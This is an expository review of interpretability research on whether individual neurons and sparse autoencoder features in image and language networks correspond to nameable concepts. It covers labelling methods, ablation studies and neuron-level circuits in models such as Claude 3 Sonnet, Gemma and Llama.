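Whether a network learns local codes can also depend on its units' activation function. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, describes an early study by Berkeley and colleagues in which networks learned some local codes with Gaussian units but none with the usual sigmoid units. A sigmoid unit's activation keeps rising with its weighted sum, while a Gaussian unit's peaks at one value of the sum and falls on either side. A single Gaussian unit can therefore compute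 "exactly one of x and y", which a single threshold unit can't. Gale and colleagues found local codes with sigmoid units, so Gaussian units aren't essential, at least when the data contain a shortcut.

### Descriptions with AND, OR and NOT

A unit that matches no single concept may still match a combination of concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for such combinations for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another scene network. Their program started with the best single concepts for each unit. It then joined each to further concepts with AND, OR or NOT, kept the ten formulas with the best overlap, and repeated these two steps until the formulas contained up to ten concepts.

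One unit's best single label was "bullring", with an overlap score of 0.05. A formula combining ten concepts raised the score to 0.17. It included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, but excluded football fields. The unit evidently responded to sports grounds, and "bullring" was the closest single label available.

The average score across all units rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, because the longer search also includes the shorter formulas. A score of 0.099 is still low, since it means that, on average, a unit and its formula agreed on about a tenth of the area that either one covered.

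Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned some meaningful combination, and that the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. The 88 included 28 whose formulas looked like nonsense. For example, the images showed that a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responded to vertical rails, which the data set had no label for. Anyone who counted the unrelated words in its formula would have called this unit polysemantic.

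They also applied the method to a language network that classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Some of its units also had simple formulas, but these described unreliable shortcuts. One unit became active, and made the answer "contradiction" more likely, when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second did not. Accuracy on inputs that activated the better-described units tended to be higher in the scene network (a correlation of 0.31) but lower in the language network (−0.60). A unit with a clear name can therefore be a sign that the network has learned a shortcut.

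### What the strongest examples leave out

Both the single labels and the formulas for image units describe only the top 0.5% of activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect that range accounts for. They took ResNet-50, a larger image network, set one unit at a time to zero, and recorded how its accuracy and error changed on each test image. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the unit most:

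| Images included, strongest first | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2% has more than seven times the average effect, so each strong activation matters more, but there are very few of them. The table probably overstates the combined effect of weaker activations somewhat, because Oikarinen and Weng ignored whether each change helped or hurt. Thousands of tiny changes in both directions therefore add up to a large total, even if they mostly cancel out in the network's overall performance.

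A unit's weaker activations can also have a different subject from its strongest ones. One unit in the network's last block responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. A researcher who saw only its top fifteen images would have labelled it "snow". Like the head-and-lamp direction, this unit mixes subjects, but here training produced the mixture in a single neuron.

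Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its whole range of activation. The description for a snow unit starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They test a description by using it to predict the unit's activations on new images. A separate model judges which concepts each image contains. This is a better test than looking at the images that activate the unit most, because a description that omits the dogs will give bad predictions. Unlike the logical formulas, a sum can also show that a unit responds more to one concept than to another.

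### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, try to keep both the logic and the grades. They call the inputs possible worlds and identify a proposition with the set of worlds where it is true. In 1986, Hinton similarly proposed specifying the set of people who activate a unit, which avoids awkward questions about whether a network really understands "old".

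On their account, a unit's activation on each input is the strength of its evidence that this input is the actual one. To update on a unit, an observer multiplies the probability of every input by e raised to that activation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The unit's support for a proposition is half the natural logarithm of the change in the odds:

support = ½ × ln(odds after the update ÷ odds before)

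For example, a network might be shown four equally likely images of digits. One of its neurons has activations of 2 and 1 on two images of a 3, 1 on an image of an 8, and 0 on an image of a 1.

| Proposition | Odds before | Odds after | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit has a curve (3, 3 or 8) | 3 | 12.8 | 0.73 |
| The digit is a 3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.50 |
| The digit is an 8 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.15 |

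This unit supports two propositions to different degrees and counts slightly against a third, even though the 8 activates it. We don't have to decide which of these the unit "really" detects.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on LeNet, a classic network for recognizing handwritten digits. For each digit, they found the 20 units in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against it, and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, this always stopped the network from giving the correct answer. Making it choose a particular wrong digit worked only about 60% of the time for most digits. These tests support the method for groups of units, but provide little evidence about any one of the 20.

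Comparing the strengths of different units is problematic because strength depends on the scale of a unit's activations. Doubling all four activations in the example doubles the support for "3" from 0.5 to 1. In a network with ReLUs, one can double a unit's activations and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output, yet the method would assign the unit a different strength.

### One unit, several verdicts

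These studies disagree about how common nameable units are, partly because they measure different things. Suppose someone tests a unit on 1,000 pictures, 50 of which show dogs. Its activation is about 0.9 for 45 of the dog pictures and 0.1 for the other five. It is 0.6 for 50 pictures of other furry animals and zero for the remaining 900.

| Measure | Result | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs among the ten strongest pictures | 10 out of 10 | A pure dog detector |
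| Average for dogs minus average for the rest | 0.82 − 0.03 = 0.79 | Highly selective |
| Overlap of dogs with the top 0.5% of pictures | 5 ÷ 50 = 0.10 | A detector, by the 0.04 standard |
| Dogs among pictures with an activation above 0.5 | 45 out of 95 | Dogs about half the time |
| Weakest dog minus strongest other picture | 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 | No local code |

All five numbers are correct. The first measures what the unit's strongest activity indicates, and the last measures whether an observer could always tell dogs from everything else. The average looks impressive mainly because the 900 pictures with no response lower the figure for everything that isn't a dog. The fourth row is the most useful for someone who wants to use the unit as a dog alarm, because only it shows how often the alarm would be false.

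### Grandmother cells in hospital records

For *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), Knauer and Rodner looked for highly selective units in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it emergency department records and had it predict four things, such as whether a patient would need intensive care within twelve hours. The concepts they looked for were diagnostic codes, such as those for transport accidents or congenital malformations. The network had 12 layers with 192 units each, or 2,304 in all.

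For each concept, they ranked all the units by mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the concept applies. A unit's surprisal for a concept is the negative logarithm of the fraction of units that rank at least as high. Its selectivity for the concept is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts. A unit that ranks high for one concept and low for the rest therefore has a selectivity near 1 for that concept.

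| Prediction | Concept of the best unit | Surprisal | Selectivity | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | No |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | No |

No unit had a selectivity above 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner report no grandmother cells. But they count the two significant results as evidence that moderately selective units can arise without anyone training for them.

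Even that may be generous, because the measure depends on ranks. For every concept, some unit must rank first and get the maximum surprisal of 7.74, even if it reveals little about the diagnosis. A surprisal of 6.13 corresponds to fifth place out of 2,304, so four other units were more informative about congenital malformations than the one that looks most selective for them. The names are also uncertain. When the patient had been in a transport accident, the inputs most closely tied to the second unit were recent hospital stays, oxygen levels and an urgency score. Knauer and Rodner suggest that the unit may encode signs of a chest injury, but the same three inputs would fit many seriously ill patients who had not been in a transport accident.

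A few months later, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, replaced the ranks with the mutual information itself, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They also compared each result with results from shuffled patient diagnoses. Fewer than 1% of units were now significantly informative and selective. The top concepts were now completely different, and included cancer, obesity, depression and heart failure. The new measure may not be the only reason, since Knauer and colleagues also used a newer version of TabPFN with twice as many layers and left out diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases.

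The new selectivity score still depends on how many concepts are on the list. If a unit has a mutual information of 0.2 with one diagnosis and 0.01 with every other, its selectivity is 0.47 on a list of 24 broad diagnoses but 0.05 on a list of 354 narrow ones, even though its response to the first diagnosis is the same.

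## Whether learned features read better than neurons

Neurons match nameable concepts more often than random directions do, but a harder test is to compare them with directions learned from the network's own activations. The standard method for learning these directions is the sparse autoencoder. People usually find the learned directions easier to name than neurons, but there is much less evidence that they are the network's true parts.

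### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the network under study. It has a long list of entries, each with its own direction, and it has to rebuild each vector from only a few of them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic had released that March. They took each activation vector x from the residual stream halfway through the model. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes an activation for each entry:

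activation of entry i = ReLU(weighted sum of x + bias), with separate weights and a separate bias for each entry

The second half, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

rebuilt x = constant vector + (activation 1 × direction 1) + (activation 2 × direction 2) + …

This is the additive model of a layer again, except that training has to find the directions. It adjusts all the weights to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

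squared distance between x and rebuilt x + λ × (sum over entries of activation × length of direction)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. It includes the lengths of the directions because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by combining tiny activations with very long directions.

The layer with two neurons turned by 45 degrees shows how the penalty can lead training to the right directions. An autoencoder could rebuild that layer's vectors exactly from entries along the neuron axes, or from one entry for "red" and one for "round". The two lists have different penalties (with λ = 1):

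| Object | Activation vector | Penalty with entries along the neuron axes | Penalty with entries for "red" and "round" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Round only | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Red and round | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 2 |

The entries for "red" and "round" have the lower average penalty if the features are sparse enough, which here means that objects with exactly one of the properties are more than 1.41 times as common as objects with both.

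The three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 were active on each token (a word or part of a word). In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the entries were never active over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use.

Researchers usually call the entries "features". That word can mislead, because it suggests that every entry matches a property that the network represents.

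### From a direction to a label

Training produces directions without labels, so researchers label each entry as they would a neuron, from the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to do so. One entry for Claude 3 Sonnet responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text.

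As with neurons in image networks, the examples that produce the strongest activations are weak evidence on their own. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated single coordinates or random directions in BERT, an earlier language model. They found a pattern for 80% of the coordinates and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

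Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the labels of four features matched about 1,000 activating passages per feature, from 0 if the label was irrelevant to 3 if it cleanly identified the text. Passages that activated a feature strongly fit its label well, and those that activated it weakly fit less well. These ratings test whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a feature activates every time its concept appears.

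*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a common automated test. A language model described each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second model read the description and guessed which of 100 other passages activated the feature. Exactly half did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The inactive passages were chosen at random, so few would be near misses. The description "medicine" could therefore score well for a feature that responds only to cancer.

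### Comparisons with neurons

An autoencoder would be unnecessary if its entries simply copied neurons. Templeton and colleagues checked whether they did by comparing a random sample of entries from the smallest autoencoder with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled entries, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

They then inspected 50 random entries and 50 random neurons by hand. The neurons seemed much harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. In an automated comparison of 100 entries with 100 neurons, Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the entries. The entries also scored higher on the 0-to-3 scale than neurons from the preceding layer.

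In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test with human readers. They recruited 560 people for three experiments on ResNet-50, an image network, and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks. They chose 80 neurons from 43 layers. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used matrix factorisation to find ten directions whose sums approximated the layer's activations on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. This method is simpler than a sparse autoencoder, but both rebuild activations from a learned list of directions.

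Each participant worked with only neurons or only learned directions. In each trial, they saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction, nine that barely activated it, and two new images. They chose which new image belonged with the strongly activating group, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment | Correct for learned directions | Correct for neurons |
|---|---|---|
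| Photographs only | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Photographs, with similar categories in both groups | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Photographs and synthetic images | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The second experiment addressed a flaw in the first. If all the strongly activating images show fish and all the others show monkeys, a participant can choose the new fish image without noticing what the neuron responds to. In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues matched the categories of the two sets of images where they could. The learned directions had a significant advantage in all three experiments, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

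Colin and colleagues call their measure a loose proxy for interpretability, since people can see that images belong together without being able to say why. The selection also favoured the learned directions, because each was the most prominent of ten fitted to a neuron's top images, while nobody had picked the neurons for having consistent images. The experiments therefore show that one can usually find a more consistent direction among a neuron's top images, but not that a typical learned direction is more consistent than a typical neuron.

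They also set each neuron or direction to zero and measured how far the network's score for the image fell. Outside the first group of layers, removing a direction lowered the score more. But a direction can involve many neurons, so removing it can change much more of the layer than removing one neuron does.

### Different runs find different features

Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features stay the same when it is retrained on the same data with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights. If the autoencoder had discovered the network's true parts, retraining should produce the same features. Frequent and clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary.

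Estimates of how many entries two autoencoders share depend on what counts as a match. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of the entries in one autoencoder had a direction that overlapped by at least 0.7 with a direction in another. But those autoencoders had only 3,072 entries each, and the comparison did not include the encoder weights.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stricter test to study the effect of the amount of training data. They paired entries one to one with those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. A pair counted as a match only if the encoder weights and the decoder directions both overlapped by at least 0.7. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the share of matching entries rose with the amount of data:

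| Training tokens | Entries that match the 500-million-token autoencoder |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% |
| 25 million | 17% |
| 50 million | 29% |

After 25 million tokens, the autoencoder preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. Two autoencoders can therefore preserve predictions about equally well with mostly different entries. In one pair of entries with moderate overlap, the entry from the smaller run responded to medical topics such as cancer, and the other responded to mathematical expressions and code.

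Even these figures may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the entry has the same number in both lists, though each list has many thousands of entries. This suggests that the runs started from the same random weights, which would explain some of the agreement.

Gerasimov and colleagues give the best reply in a 2026 study, which Ghosh and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both discuss. They found that the entries that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The unstable entries mostly respond to rare surface patterns and have little effect individually, but as a group they lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. The round cloud of red and round objects had the same ambiguity, because it had no preferred directions. If this explanation is right, researchers can trust the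 subspace and interpret its entries together, but they can learn little about the network from a label on one unstable entry.

### Splitting and absorption

Longer lists of learned features often replace one entry with several narrower ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of an entry for the word "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". This split is useful, but the sparsity penalty can also produce entries that match no separate feature of the network.

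Suppose the autoencoder for the two-neuron layer can learn a third entry, whose direction lies halfway between "red" and "round". For an object with both properties, this entry alone can rebuild the vector with a penalty of 1.41, instead of 2 for using "red" and "round" together. An encoder with ReLUs can activate this entry for those objects only, so training would favour an entry for "red and round" even though the layer contains only two features. Something similar may happen in real models. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues found that a two-valued feature in the language model GPT-2 small was spread over at least ten entries, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

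Absorption makes an entry go silent where its label says that it should be active. Suppose that a network has a feature for words that start with "s" and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions of length 1. The word "short" has both features. The autoencoder can save on the penalty by adding the "s" direction to the direction of the "short" entry:

| Word | Entries active without absorption | Penalty | Entries active with absorption | Penalty |
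|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | "starts with s" | 1 | "starts with s" | 1 |
| short | "starts with s" and "short" | 2 | "short" only | 1.41 |

Both versions rebuild the vectors exactly. But with absorption, someone who relies on the "starts with s" entry will conclude that "short" does not start with "s". Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. When they removed the "short" entry's contribution, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to other letters, while no other entry changed it by more than 0.5. Across many autoencoders, they reported average absorption rates of up to 35%, although they tested only first-letter spelling.

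Shi and colleagues reply that these are faults of the training objective, not evidence about the network. The example supports them, since it needs only two features with perpendicular directions and no superposition. Their reply defends the idea that concepts are directions, but it doesn't help someone who has to rely on the entries.

A different objective may reduce splitting. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues broke up a small language model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components. Their training required that any combination of the components marked as unimportant for an input could be removed without changing the output. When they allowed eight times as many components, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas in the activation-based methods they compared it with, the number in use grew with the number allowed. However, a deliberate search still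 found removals that changed the output drastically, so the requirement was only partly met.

### What the entries leave out

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activation vectors, so up to 35% remained unexplained. Longer lists help, but with diminishing returns. Engels and colleagues fitted a formula to autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family:

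unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of entries)^(−0.317)

This formula gives 31% for 16,384 entries and 22% for a million. It also implies that no list would get below 18.6%, however long, but that is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested. Some of the remainder has structure, because a weighted sum of the activation vector's components could partly predict it.

The share of variation explained is also a poor guide to what matters for the network's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a model's vectors for concepts into two parts. One part, along 16 directions chosen for their effect on the model's output words, held only 6 to 7% of the variation. Swapping this part for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped. An autoencoder could therefore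 explain 90% of the variation and still miss much of what determines the output.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an autoencoder needs to learn its directions at all to score well. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B as usual, but in one version they kept each decoder direction at an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These constrained autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones. On the automated test of labels, for example, they scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues give these overall comparisons between ordinary autoencoders and their partly random baselines:

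| Test | Ordinary | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a thing but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

The constraint is fairly loose, because an overlap of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost every other direction, so a turn that large can raise its overlap with a real feature from about zero to 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the explained share fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6.

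The label test also provides little evidence about decoder directions, because the encoder determines when an entry is active, and the encoder could still learn. A random encoder is the more relevant control for labels, and with one, only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7. Learning therefore matters for labels, but a high average score cannot show that the directions are the network's own.

In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variation. Three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common, and the best type recovered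 43%. This is stronger evidence than the scores on Gemma because the true directions are known. However, the features were independent of one another, unlike those of a language model.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. Other controls show that autoencoders do pick up what a network has learned. Shi and colleagues tested them on a network trained on chess moves, where the true positions of the pieces are known. The autoencoders reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders fitted to an untrained network, but linear probes scored 0.98. A probe usually works better when researchers already know which concept to look for. The main advantage of an autoencoder is that it can help them find concepts they hadn't thought to look for.

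Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested entries by their effects instead of by the texts that activate them. They used the model's weights to work out which words each entry makes more likely. By their criteria, about a quarter of the entries for two Gemma models favoured a coherent group of words, such as "frozen", "ice" and "chilled". They then removed such entries one at a time in larger models and compared each with another entry with an equally large contribution. Removing the coherent entry changed the score of its top word more in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Some difference was almost inevitable because they had chosen entries that favour particular words, so the result mainly shows that later layers do not cancel the effect.

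### Six levels of claim about a feature

Much of this disagreement comes from using evidence for one kind of claim to support another. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels. An entry that Templeton and colleagues studied in detail, which responds to errors in computer code, shows how they differ:

| Level | What the claim says | Evidence for the code-error entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations contain some information about the property | Good: it responds to a misspelled variable in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in English prose |
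| 2. Accessibility | A stated method reads the property to within a stated error | Missing: this needs a measure of how many errors it misses |
| 3. Identification | The direction is the one that the network uses for the property | Missing: this needs at least a check that other training runs find it too |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same with the rebuilt activations in place of the originals | Indirect: the autoencoder explains at least 65% of the variation, which is not a test of behaviour |
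| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour in the way claimed | Good for the examples tested |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions | Missing |

An entry can have good evidence at a higher level without having it at every lower level. The code-error entry, for example, has good evidence at level 5 but not at levels 2 and 3. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other entries represent other kinds of errors.

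The evidence at level 5 comes from setting the entry's activation by hand. At three times its normal maximum, the model reported an error in correct code. At minus five times the maximum, the model was given faulty code and produced the output the code would have had without the fault. Both settings are extreme, and the second never occurs naturally, because a ReLU cannot produce a negative activation. The results show that the direction can change how the model handles errors, but they show less about what it does at ordinary strengths.

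When Templeton and colleagues repeated the negative setting with a prompt for a new line of code at the end, the model rewrote the faulty function without the fault, which they had not expected. The label "code error" fits this result in hindsight, but a level-6 explanation would have let them predict it, along with the changes in wording that make the effect disappear.

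## Whether the network uses the neurons that we can name

A unit can respond reliably to beds even if nothing later in the network depends on it. To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers ablate it (fix its activation at zero or at its average value) and see what changes. Early ablation results suggested that the most selective units were no more important than the rest.

### Removing one unit at a time

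Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in three image networks and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity for a class of images:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) ÷ (sum of the same two averages)

A unit with the same average activation for every class has a selectivity of 0, and a unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less harm, although nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In a larger network for photographs, selective units were also no more important than other units.

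Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As they removed units, these networks lost accuracy faster than normally trained ones. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit affected each class in an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit for beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. The overall figure changes little because a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers it by only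 0.06 points.

The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a selective unit tended to do less damage overall, but it did more damage to the worst-affected class. Looking only at the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain why removing a bed unit mainly harms the recognition of bedrooms and hostels.

### Units with backups

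Removing one unit at a time can miss units that have backups. Suppose three units all detect beds, and a later unit for bedrooms turns on if at least one of them is active. Removing any one of the three changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing all three keeps the bedroom unit off.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports this kind of redundancy in a language model. Removing a readable unit that separated function words from content words barely changed the model's predictions, because many other units carried the same feature. The paper recommends removing the feature's direction instead, which removes the feature from all of these units at once. So an active unit can be good evidence that the network is using a feature, even if the network does not need that unit.

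Ablation also cannot show whether a network had to learn selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation tests only networks that have already trained with those units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised selectivity during training, and found that less selective networks were more robust to corrupted inputs.

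Removing groups of neurons has given clearer results in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that distinguish between the senses of words such as "match" and "light". In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing matched groups of other neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

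*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much sharper division in six models. Removing the neurons with the largest estimated effects on language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models then made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. The researchers chose neurons by their effects, so the result shows that some neurons specialise, but not that a person could name what each one detects.

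### Two hundred neurons for subject and verb

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also started from a behaviour. They looked for a small circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They used four tasks:

| Task | Sentence so far | Verb | Changed sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
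| Inside a clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each task, they used 300 such pairs to choose neurons and another 40 to test the choice. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by how strongly a small change in that activation would affect the model's preference for the right verb. They measured this preference as the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.

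They then kept the highest-ranked neurons and fixed the rest at their average activations. Two measures describe how well such a circuit works:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − baseline) ÷ (whole model − baseline)

completeness = (everything except the circuit − baseline) ÷ (whole model − baseline)

Each term is an average preference for the right verb, and the baseline is the preference when every candidate unit is set to its average value. Suppose the preference is 4.5 for the whole model, 4.3 for the circuit alone, 0.9 for everything except the circuit, and 0.5 for the baseline. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.10. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

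The completeness score helps detect backups. A circuit with only one of the three bed units would have a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness would also be 1, because the other two bed units would keep the bedroom unit on without it.

Arora and colleagues got close to perfect scores on both measures with about 200 neurons. The model has 458,752 neurons of this kind, 14,336 in each of 32 layers. Because the researchers counted a neuron separately at each word position, the circuit may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons.

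Circuits built from sparse autoencoder entries were about the same size as neuron circuits when the researchers estimated importance with a method that treats the model as approximately linear around each input. With an older method, which averages over several intermediate activations, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits. Neurons also did about as well as autoencoder entries in two Gemma 2 models.

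### Before or after the output projection

Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers took their measurements at a different point in the layer. A layer in Llama computes 14,336 activations. An output projection then multiplies each activation by that neuron's list of 4,096 weights and sums the lists, and the layer adds the resulting 4,096 numbers to the residual stream. Earlier studies often treated these 4,096 outputs as the neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits were about 100 times smaller when they used the activations before the projection, although there are 3.5 times as many activations as outputs.

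A layer with two active neurons and four output numbers shows why. One neuron detects plurals and the other detects commas:

| Contribution | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural neuron | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comma neuron | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before the projection, a circuit for plurals needs only one neuron. After the projection, it needs all four output numbers to keep the plural neuron's full contribution, and these also include the comma neuron's contribution. Outputs 2 and 3 are zero even though the plural neuron is active. Like the coordinates of the residual stream, the output numbers are not a privileged basis.

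The importance scores fit this explanation. They varied more among activations than among output numbers, so a few neurons could account for more of the behaviour. The most important neurons were also spread across many layers, while the most important output numbers were concentrated in the last two.

### From Dallas to Austin

A circuit of 200 neurons helps explain a model only if we can work out what those neurons do. Arora and colleagues examined the neurons in a larger circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At the word "secretaries", the important neurons generally encoded whether the noun was singular or plural. At the word before the verb, they generally encoded the form of the verb.

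The automatic labels often missed this. One label described a neuron as responding to "direct references to objects or concepts", but the researchers read the examples and found that it responded to plural subjects such as "they".

They then tested a circuit that should carry out several steps of reasoning. They asked an instruction-tuned version of Llama 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold for importance. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

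To test these labels, they multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. On most of the 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

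The results support an intermediate step through Texas, because a general disruption would not have produced the capital of another state. But choosing 23 neurons for their clear labels makes a tidy explanation more likely, and the other 234 remained active during the test. The labels are also approximate, since one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

### Different examples, different neurons

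The agreement sentences follow fixed templates, which may make the same neurons more likely to recur. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for recurring neurons in five models on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice questions and logic. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the neurons by importance and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up only about 4% of a typical circuit.

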